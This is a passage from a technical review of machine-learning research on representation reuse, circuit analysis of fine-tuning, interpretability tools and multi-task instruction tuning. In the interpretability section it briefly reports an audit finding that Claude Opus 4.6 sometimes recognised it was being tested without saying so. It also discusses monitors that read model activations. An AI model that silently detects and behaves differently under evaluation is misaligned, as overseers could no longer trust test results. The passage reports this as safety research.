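An attempt to build regularity into gradient descent appeared in November 2026. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a team that includes two of Kumar's co-authors, trained a second network alongside the main one. The second network, an autoencoder, squeezes the main network's activations into a few numbers and tries to rebuild them. The main network then minimises

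L = L(task) + λ × L(rebuilding)

where λ sets how much the rebuilding error counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so they cost less. The researchers rescale the activations first, because otherwise the main network could lower the cost just by shrinking them. The autoencoder learns only from the activations that it already rebuilds best. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones and stop penalising them.

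On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced units whose images were visibly more symmetrical than those from ordinary training. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks in the published examples drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues had judged by eye how orderly the units' images were, so they added a task with a numerical result.

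The task was division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number z for which yz and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. The network, a small transformer, trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such a network soon gets all its training problems right but may need tens of thousands more steps to solve the other half, a delay called grokking.

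With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 steps to solve 99 percent of the unseen problems. The median fell to 8,000 steps with the fastest version of the autoencoder, which compresses the transformer's attention weights (the numbers that set how much one symbol in the equation influences another). Without weight decay, the same version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs never succeeded.

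Part of the gain may depend little on the autoencoder learning regularities. One version took 13,000 steps with a trained autoencoder and 33,000 with one whose random weights never changed, which was still a threefold improvement over weight decay alone. In the fastest version, however, seven of eight runs with a fixed autoencoder did not succeed in the time allowed. The step counts also exclude the training of the autoencoder. The experiment shows that pressure towards compressible activations can help a small network find a general rule sooner, but it did not test whether the network's features then transfer better to a different task.

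### The conjecture about large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured in the same way, which would make them worse at generalising, learning new things and being creative. Most of their evidence is behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three times with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4o drew a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape. One would expect these failures if a model had separate mechanisms for similar jobs, but also if it had one mechanism and sometimes failed to apply it.

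GPT-4 added up the animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its internal representation might still be fractured, since the network trained to draw the skull also produced a perfect image despite its fractured representation. This inference is fair, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute by testing outputs, because mistakes support it and correct answers don't count against it. Settling the question requires examining the model's internal representations.

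Studies of networks' internals give mixed evidence on whether their representations are fractured or unified. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on Othello moves. It found that the transformer tracked the state of the board with many narrow rules, each for particular squares, instead of the general rules of the game. Sheppard and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week with smooth, simple structures. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the risk of fracture seriously but agrees with earlier authors that some networks find simple structures that apply across their whole domain. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may unify topics with plenty of training data and remain fractured on the rest, which fits both kinds of finding but is still a guess.

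*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect fracture. Models can produce the same observed outputs and still respond differently when someone edits one of their internal mechanisms, much as a model may predict planetary orbits well without representing the law of gravity. Training on prediction error alone therefore does little to make a network learn the right mechanisms. Thomas leaves experiments to future work, and the argument does not establish how often the problem occurs or how much it harms reuse.

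### Which distinctions later tasks need

An untidy representation might still serve a new task well, and a tidy one might lack something the task requires. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, therefore define reuse relative to a stated family of future tasks. Call the family H. Two inputs x and x′ belong to the same group if

h(x) = h(x′) for every task h in H.

An encoder has to distinguish inputs that differ in their answer to any task, but it may merge inputs that have the same answers to every task. If the tasks ask whether an object is red and whether it is large, there are four possible combinations of answers. Adding a task that asks whether the object is on the left or the right makes eight. An encoder that discards position is sufficient for the first two tasks but not for all three. No new head can recover the position, because the encoder produces the same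 vector for a large red object on the left as for one on the right.

Reuse can also fail when the encoder has kept every distinction. For example, the encoder might store size and colour as two numbers. If the order is the same for every object, a head can learn it. But if the order varies between objects and nothing indicates which order applies, the vector (3, 1) may mean size 3 and colour 1 or size 1 and colour 3, and no single head can interpret both cases correctly.

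Meng and colleagues combine the two cases in one condition. A head can solve a task perfectly if and only if the encoder never maps inputs that need different answers to the same vector. This assumes the head can be arbitrarily complex. With a simple head, keeping more information can make performance worse. Suppose the later task is to say whether two yes-or-no properties differ. A linear head can solve it perfectly if the encoder stores only that answer, but must get at least one of the four combinations wrong if the encoder stores the two properties separately.

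### Scrambled coordinates

To isolate the second kind of failure, Meng and colleagues took frozen encoders, applied reversible changes to their output vectors and trained new heads on the result. With the original vectors, the average score was 0.4096. Changing all the vectors in the same way gave 0.4099, as one would expect from the rotation argument. When different samples received different changes, the scores fell:

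| Changes applied to the vectors | Score of the new heads |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One, shared by all samples | 0.4099 |
| Two, divided among the samples | 0.3449 |
| Four | 0.2679 |
| Eight | 0.1836 |
| Varying from sample to sample | 0.0154 |

The researchers then reversed the change on each sample, and the score returned to 0.4096 in every case. The information had still been present, but in a form that a shared head could not use.

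This experiment shows how much damage inconsistent coordinates could do, but the experimenters introduced the inconsistency themselves. It is not known how often trained encoders have it. It might arise naturally in a pathology encoder that represents the same tissue differently for two makes of scanner, although real scanners also change what information reaches the encoder.

### Preserving distinctions during training

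Meng and colleagues studied lost distinctions by comparing encoders trained only on a source task with encoders that also learned to predict a chosen set of distinctions. The second group minimised L(source) + λ × L(distinctions). The researchers then discarded all the heads, froze the encoders and trained new heads on later tasks. Their main measure, reuse with few labels, averages the accuracy of the new heads over training sets with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples of each state to be distinguished.

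In experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, nine pairs of networks were matched by their source scores. The scores within a pair differed by 0.0036 on average, but the networks trained to preserve distinctions scored 0.1718 higher when reused with few labels. With ordinary image classification as the source task, the source accuracies were 0.7535 and 0.7602, and the difference in reuse was 0.0768. The better network in each comparison had extra labels in training, so the two networks did not receive the same information. The comparisons show that the source score doesn't reflect what those labels added.

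The benefit depends on how many labels the later task has. In another experiment, each input was in one of three states (match, mismatch or unknown), and the later tasks were questions about two inputs, such as whether either was a match or whether both were in the same state. Each test used a combination of states that neither the encoder nor the new head had been trained on. The researchers dropped three of the 24 tests in advance because even a head given the true states failed them. On the other 21, preserving the states improved reuse by 0.1715 with few labels. With all the available labels, the gain was 0.0241, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0260 to 0.0992, so there may have been no gain.

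Meng and colleagues also tried random and shuffled states as extra targets. In a related comparison, reuse was 0.58 lower with random states and 0.66 lower with shuffled states than with the true ones, and far lower than in encoders trained on the source task alone. Caruana's shuffled labels had only removed the advantage of multi-task training, whereas the wrong targets here did serious harm. The comparison with source-only training is therefore a better measure of the method's benefit than the comparison with these controls.

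Another experiment varied how fine the preserved distinctions were. The classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 broad groups of five. The extra training labels either gave all five classes in a group the same label or split them into two, three, four or five sets. The researchers trained 25 networks of each of two designs, all with source scores within a range fixed beforehand.

| Sizes of the sets within each group of five | Reuse, ResNet-18 | Reuse, DenseNet-121 |
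|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| 3, 2 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.321 | 0.326 |

Finer labels led to better reuse in both designs, though the whole range is only about 0.05. The researchers expected these distinctions to matter for the later tasks.

The order reversed when the new tasks weren't chosen to match the preserved distinctions. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn pictures, 15 networks all reached a source accuracy of 1.0000. Across 1,004 tests with new rules, networks trained on the source task alone averaged 0.6410 with few labels, while those trained to preserve the chosen distinctions averaged 0.6040. The source-only networks scored higher in all five matched pairs, but the difference shrank to 0.0028 with full data. Preserving some distinctions can therefore make an encoder slightly worse for tasks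 that need others.

### Choosing a pretrained model

A benchmark score measures an encoder and a head together on the benchmark's own tasks. These experiments give no reason to expect two pretrained models with nearly the same score to do equally well on other tasks. A better test is to list the distinctions that the intended tasks require, freeze each candidate encoder, train new heads on as many labelled examples as the real project will have, and compare the results on held-out data. If labels are abundant, the choice of encoder may hardly matter.

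The experiments compared models with matched source scores, so they don't measure how well a large difference in scores predicts reuse. A model that is far ahead on a relevant benchmark may well be the better choice. The test with new heads also covers only the tasks and inputs included in it. In the study of tumour slides by Chai and colleagues, some models performed similarly on slides from a familiar laboratory but very differently on slides from other institutions.

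## How fine-tuning changes a language model's existing mechanisms

Training new heads on a frozen encoder shows how useful the encoder's existing representations are. People who adapt a language model usually fine-tune it instead, and a higher score afterwards could come from new mechanisms or from improvements to existing ones. To tell which, a researcher has to find the parts of the model that do the task before and after fine-tuning. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for the simple skill of tracking which object is in which box.

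### Seven boxes

A typical prompt starts with "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", continues until seven boxes each hold an object, and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and a random choice among the seven objects is right 14 percent of the time. The list names each object before its box, while the question names the box first, so a model can't succeed by finding the same text earlier in the prompt and copying what followed it.

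The base model, Meta's Llama-7B (released in 2023, with about 7 billion weights), answered 66 percent of 500 prompts correctly. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, scored 67 percent. Goat-7B, fine-tuned on computer-generated arithmetic, scored 82 percent, although its extra training did not involve boxes. Goat's developers had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. To check whether using LoRA mattered, Prakash and colleagues also studied FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same arithmetic with all its weights free to change, and it also scored 82 percent.

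### Finding the circuit

Llama is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector that it updates over 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each vector separately. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

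The basic tool for finding a circuit is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves some activations from one run and inserts them into the other. If the output changes, those activations mattered. Prakash and colleagues used a refined form, path patching, which alters only what one component passes to another:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and record the probability p of the correct object.
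2. Run it on a second prompt with random objects, labels and question, and save the activations.
3. Run the normal prompt again, but replace the signal along one path with the signal saved from the second prompt. Record the new probability p′.
4. Give the path the score (p′ − p)/p, and keep the paths with the lowest scores.

If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the path scores −0.25.

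The analysis worked backwards from the answer. The heads that affect it most directly draw on the token "apple" itself. The next search found the heads that guide those heads, and two more searches reached the start of the chain. When the model runs, five heads at the first mention of F gather information from that part of the list. Another 20 then pick this up at the F in the question, seven bring it to the last word of the prompt, and 40 use it to find and copy the object.

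Path patching ranks the heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. The researchers started with 90 and dropped those that contributed less than 1 percent to performance, which left 72. A few heads appear in more than one group, so the circuit contains 67 different heads out of 1,024. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and left the MLPs running. The circuit alone scored 66 percent, the same as the whole model. Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero.

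### What the heads pass on

The heads that matter could be transmitting the object, the label of the box or the object's position in the list. To find out which, Prakash and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for which these possibilities predict different answers.

Suppose one prompt lists a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. Another lists a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. The researcher inserts the output of some heads from the second run into the first. The answer should become "computer" if those heads carry the object, or "cross", the third object in the first list, if they carry the position. A similar pair of prompts tests whether they carry the box label.

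An optimisation program then searched each group for the heads whose replacement best produced each predicted answer. All 40 of the final heads carried the object, while 14 of the 20 heads at the question's label and five of the seven at the last word carried the position. The model therefore mainly finds the box's position in the list and fetches the object from there. The five heads at the start of the chain responded to none of the three tests. The researchers named them "structure readers" after the tokens they attend to, but did not establish what they do.

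### The same heads after fine-tuning

The researchers next tested Llama's circuit, unchanged, in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In Goat and FLoat, these heads alone did better than the whole of Llama. They also carried the same kinds of information as before.

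To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from Goat into Llama. They gave both models the same prompt and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama with the output of the same heads in Goat. Patching the heads that bring the position to the last word raised Llama's accuracy substantially, and patching the heads that retrieve the object raised it to Goat's level. Patching from FLoat gave similar results. Goat and Llama evidently still encode this information in much the same directions. The swap would probably fail between two models trained separately, because their directions need not match.

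The object-fetching heads come last, so their output in Goat already reflects any improvement in the heads before them. The swap therefore shows that the whole gain is present by that stage, but not that those heads produced it.

Fine-tuning also seems to have brought in more heads. A fresh search in Goat found a circuit of 175:

| Group | In Llama's circuit | In Goat's circuit | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
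| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Heads that detect the position | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Heads that transmit the position | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Heads that fetch the object | 40 | 68 | 27 |

Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's circuit as approximately containing Llama's, but only 54 of the original 72 entries reappear. Goat's circuit is larger partly because the researchers chose to start this search from 200 heads instead of 90. That choice doesn't explain all of the growth, because Llama's circuit falls nine points short of Goat's full accuracy.

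Perhaps the best evidence that Llama had the skill before fine-tuning comes from running Goat's circuit in the original Llama. With all the other heads set to their averages, Llama scored 77 percent, which closes about two thirds of the gap between its usual 66 percent and Goat's 82 percent without changing any weights. The researchers suspect that some of the other heads had been making the correct answer less likely.

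### New connections for arithmetic

Llama could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose tasks that the base model did badly, such as multiplication, continuing number sequences and finding least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on 80 percent of each dataset and used the rest to trace the model's circuits at successive stages of training. They also ran checks on two larger models.

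Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's importance with

score ≈ |(e′ − e) · ḡ|

where e is the signal on a normal prompt, e′ is the signal on an altered one (with a minus in place of a plus, for instance), and ḡ is the slope of the model's error, averaged over five steps between the two. They kept the top 5 percent of connections.

In the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues give a direct comparison, the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Most of the new and lost connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. They concluded that fine-tuning had rewired existing components into new circuits, and contrasted this with the finding of Prakash and colleagues. They also found that giving more trainable weights to the layers whose connections changed most improved accuracy by an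 average of 2.46 percent over standard LoRA.

The contrast is limited, because Prakash and colleagues mostly compared sets of heads, and heads also changed least in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic study. A component presumably counts as part of a circuit as long as any of its connections does, so connections can change while the set of components stays the same. The training also differed, since Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the task they examined, whereas Goat got better at tracking the contents of boxes as a side effect of training on arithmetic.

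There is also some doubt about what a circuit means in a model that can't do the task. The circuits found before fine-tuning reproduced the model's behaviour well, scoring 77.5 percent for addition and subtraction and over 80 percent for most other tasks. But much of that behaviour was wrong answers, so the connections that disappeared may never have been a method of doing arithmetic.

### Does the base model's ability decide?

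Fine-tuning may reuse a mechanism when the base model can already do the task and build one when it can't, which would reconcile the two studies. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) provides figures that test this idea, though it studies a more drastic kind of further training. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Developers can turn the first kind into the second by training it further, as they did to make Dream from Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B.

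Kong and colleagues compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after conversion on four tasks. In the names task, the model reads a short story about two people and identifies which one receives something. In the years task, it names a year later than the one in the prompt. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a phrase missing between two passages. The table shows approximate numbers of shared connections, converted from their overlap scores. Depth is the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

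| Task | Base model | Base accuracy | Connections shared, of 1,000 | Depth before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen | 96% | 324 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA | 97% | 162 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen | 96% | 450 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA | 94% | 102 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 24% | 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 25% | 62 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 63% | 367 | 13.7, 3.8 |
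| Infilling | LLaMA | 64% | 35 | 13.1, 3.9 |

The LLaMA rows fit the idea, since the model kept more connections on the two tasks it did well than on the two it did worse. Qwen's infilling result doesn't fit, because Qwen kept more connections there than on the names task despite much lower accuracy. LLaMA's result on the years task is a clearer exception, since it was right 94 percent of the time but kept only about a tenth of its connections. Kong and colleagues traced the circuits only on problems that both models in a pair had solved, so Qwen could do every Countdown problem in the comparison, yet almost none of its important connections survived.

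Shared connections can be more important than one would expect from their number. On the names task, removing them cut accuracy to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of other connections left it at about 92 percent.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is compatibility, meaning whether the old way of computing an answer still suits the new kind of training. Reading from left to right is enough for the names and years tasks, but Countdown and infilling depend on the text as a whole. On those two, the computation moved at least nine layers earlier in both model families, while on the other two it moved by less than six layers. The base models also did worst on Countdown and infilling, so these four tasks can't separate the effect of compatibility from that of the base models' ability.

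A model can't reuse a mechanism it lacks, so its initial ability probably limits how much it can reuse. But a model that can already do a task may still come to do it differently if its training changes enough. A cleaner test would keep the model, training method and circuit-tracing method the same, and vary only how well the base model does the task before fine-tuning.

How fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms matters to engineers who find the neurons a task relies on and then fine-tune only those. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) warn that for a new task, the neurons that matter before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards, so this method can freeze weights the model needs for learning. They instead fine-tune briefly on 1 percent of the data, measure how each neuron's importance begins to change, and extrapolate to estimate which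 neurons will matter after full fine-tuning.

Prakash and colleagues argued that if fine-tuning mostly enhances mechanisms the model already has, then careful development of base models should greatly reduce the risk that later training introduces dangerous behaviour. Their result, from one task with boxes, is weak evidence for this, and researchers using sparse autoencoders have linked bad behaviour after harmful fine-tuning to features that the base model already had.

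### What one explained circuit leaves out

The study required a purpose-built set of prompts, repeated searches through the attention heads, three kinds of designed prompt pairs and a new method for comparing models. It covered the simplest version of the skill, in which nothing is moved between boxes. The resulting procedure is to find the box's place in the list, pass that place on and fetch the object there. A person could follow it on paper, like the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from their networks.

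However, the procedure always gives the right answer when followed on paper, while Llama was wrong a third of the time. The explanation doesn't cover those errors or the MLPs, which hold nearly two thirds of Llama's weights. The researchers left the MLPs running but didn't analyse them.

The circuit is missing some heads, even though its accuracy matches Llama's perfectly. When the researchers removed the 40 object-fetching heads, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero, but the whole model still scored 19 percent, slightly above chance. Removing the seven heads that transmit the position left the circuit at 2 percent and the whole model at 23 percent. Other heads must therefore do some of the same work, perhaps only when the usual ones are missing.

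### Interpretability at the end of 2026

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. That proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

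Part of the reason is urgency, because developers monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Investigators also want evidence from inside a model after incidents such as attacks on real computer systems.

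Tools that translate activations into text have made faster progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector h into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to carry information about h. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and independent methods supported the finding.

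The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on text translation in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them also leaves the question about the boxes open, because a description may reveal that a vector encodes a position in a list but doesn't identify the heads that put that information there or use it.

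A related tool reads words from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes there affect its output. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by sorting activations into clusters and largely ignoring those that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably recovered the intermediate results in a model's reasoning.

Other researchers have become more hopeful about explaining the mechanisms themselves, starting with MLP neurons. Many had given up on explaining single neurons because each neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it promotes the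 word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Both claims are compatible with the argument about rotated representations, because each neuron in an MLP passes through its own nonlinear function, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes, and training can favour particular axes.

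Understanding individual neurons is not enough to explain how they work together. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts, but that researchers generally have to change many of them before the model gets the fact wrong.

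## Language models trained on many tasks and tested on new ones

Goat-7B got better at tracking the contents of boxes after training only on arithmetic. Other researchers have looked for such side effects on a larger scale by fine-tuning a language model on many tasks, or on one subject such as mathematics, and testing it on tasks left out of the training.

### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues started with LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion weights that had been trained only to predict text. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve groups by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrase its examples as plain instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into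 French. They then trained the model on a mixture of these examples, a method called instruction tuning, and named the result FLAN.

To test each type of task, the researchers removed its whole group from the mixture and tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT on the rest. FLAN is therefore a set of models, one for each group held out. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained an instruction and a question but no worked examples. The table compares FLAN with LaMDA-PT and with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights.

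| Held-out test | LaMDA-PT | LaMDA-PT with 5 or 10 examples | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 18.4 | 55.1 | – | 55.0 |
| ANLI R2, inference | 39.9 | 37.5 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 92.2 |

With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. LaMDA-PT could already translate French and answer trivia about as well as FLAN when its prompt contained a few examples, so on those tasks tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to work out the task from an instruction. On inference and story endings, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT even when LaMDA-PT was given examples, so there tuning did more than teach it to follow instructions. Tuning helped least when the test was already a text to continue. FLAN improved on LaMDA-PT in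 only three of seven such tests of common sense and pronouns.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a single model, T0, while holding out four types of task at once: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 has 11 billion weights and started from a version of Google's T5. It beat the untuned T5 on all the held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11, though GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. At least one version of T0 also beat a set of Google baseline models on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that includes logic puzzles and common misconceptions.

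The wording of a prompt could matter as much as the training. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, T0's median score rose from 33.65 to 57.93 percent when Sanh and colleagues deleted the instructions and left only the text to continue. GPT-3 was also sensitive to wording, and on one inference dataset it scored close to chance with nine of the ten prompts they tried.

The two teams got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks, and suggested that the training tasks had used up the models' capacity. T0's method helped a model with 3 billion weights. Sanh and colleagues point to T5's different pretraining and to their own more varied prompts, but neither team tested these explanations separately.

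### What counts as a new task

A model can be tested on new examples from a dataset it was trained on, a new dataset for a type of task it was trained on, or a new type of task. Both teams chose the third option, which is the strictest, but they had to judge where one type of task ends and another begins. When Wei and colleagues tested inference, they also removed paraphrase datasets from training, because judging whether two sentences mean the same is close to judging whether one follows from the other. Sanh and colleagues mostly grouped datasets by format rather than by skill, because a skill such as "common sense" can cover topics as different as school science and American customs.

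A held-out task may still have a familiar format. One of T0's prompts for natural language inference asks whether a second statement is true if the first is, and offers the answers yes, maybe and no. T0 was not trained on this task, but it was trained on many other questions about short passages.

The task may also have appeared in pretraining. Many websites list trivia questions with their answers, and a model that learns to predict such pages is training on question answering. Sanh and colleagues suspect that such text explains much of what models can do on new tasks without fine-tuning. "Held out" therefore means held out of the fine-tuning, and nobody can be sure that the task never appeared in trillions of words of pretraining text.

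Wei and colleagues checked for a narrower problem, test examples that had appeared in LaMDA-PT's pretraining text. They flagged every example that shared a run of roughly 13 words with that text and scored FLAN on the rest. On DROP, a reading test, this left only 61 of 9,536 examples, but nearly all the overlaps were in the passages rather than the questions or answers. Across datasets, FLAN did not tend to do worse on the unflagged examples. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of its scores, although the search would have missed similar exercises worded differently. Overlap also can't by itself explain why FLAN beat LaMDA-PT, because both models were pretrained on the same text.

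### Tasks that pull in opposite directions

Training on more tasks can also do harm, because errors from different tasks can push the same weights in opposite directions, as they could in the pneumonia network's shared layer. A task's gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the task's error grows as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step against the sum of the tasks' gradients.

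Suppose two tasks share two weights and have the gradients

g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1).

Their dot product is 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2, and a negative value means the tasks conflict. Their sum is (−1, 1), so a step of size 0.1 against it changes the weights by (0.1, −0.1). The error of task 1 rises by 0.1 and the error of task 2 falls by 0.3, so the total error falls by 0.2.

Two tasks' gradients can conflict without raising either task's error. With g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2), the dot product is again −2, but the same kind of step lowers the error by 0.2 on task 1 and by 0.3 on task 2. Task 1's error rises only if −g₁·g₂ is greater than the squared length of g₁, so tasks with small gradients are the most likely to get worse.

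*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposes a remedy. When the dot product is negative, the program removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In the first example this gives g₁′ = (0.2, 0.4) and, by the same rule, g₂′ = (0, 1). A step against their sum lowers the error by 0.02 on task 1 and by 0.1 on task 2. Task 1's error no longer rises, but the total error falls by 0.12 instead of 0.2. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method works well only if the program handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that the part of the gradient it removes is not always harmful.

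Two studies found that such methods were probably unnecessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the task errors and used standard techniques to stabilize training and prevent overfitting. This matched or beat the special methods, which the researchers think may work partly by preventing overfitting. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and images and found that the special methods did no better than minimizing a weighted average of the errors. Gradients may conflict at a given step without making the finished model worse.

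Another way to avoid conflict is to train only on tasks that suit each other, but this requires knowing which ones do. *ExT5* (2021) takes the opposite approach and pretrains T5 on a very broad mixture of labelled tasks. On Rainbow, a set of common-sense tests, ExT5 scored 4.6 percent above the best earlier multi-task system built for that benchmark. However, it scored only 0.7 percent above the ExT5 team's own run of ordinary T5, so most of the lead probably didn't come from the broad mixture. These models had further training on each target task, so the comparison is weak evidence about performance on unseen tasks.

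Wei and colleagues also found that training on a wider range of tasks helped with unseen ones. They added groups of tasks to the training mixture one at a time, up to seven, and the average score on three held-out groups rose with every addition except sentiment analysis. The score had not levelled off by the seventh.

### Training on mathematics alone

Much of the recent work uses mathematics as the source task, because a program can check the answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word, usually ones written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and gives each answer the weight

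A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better to other subjects, but the models also differed in size, design and data. The researchers therefore trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

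| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The gains on other reasoning tests depend heavily on ACPBench, a planning test on which the untrained model scored 10.7 and both trained models scored over 65. Without it, the averages are 36.6 before training, 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Only reinforcement learning helped broadly in this experiment.

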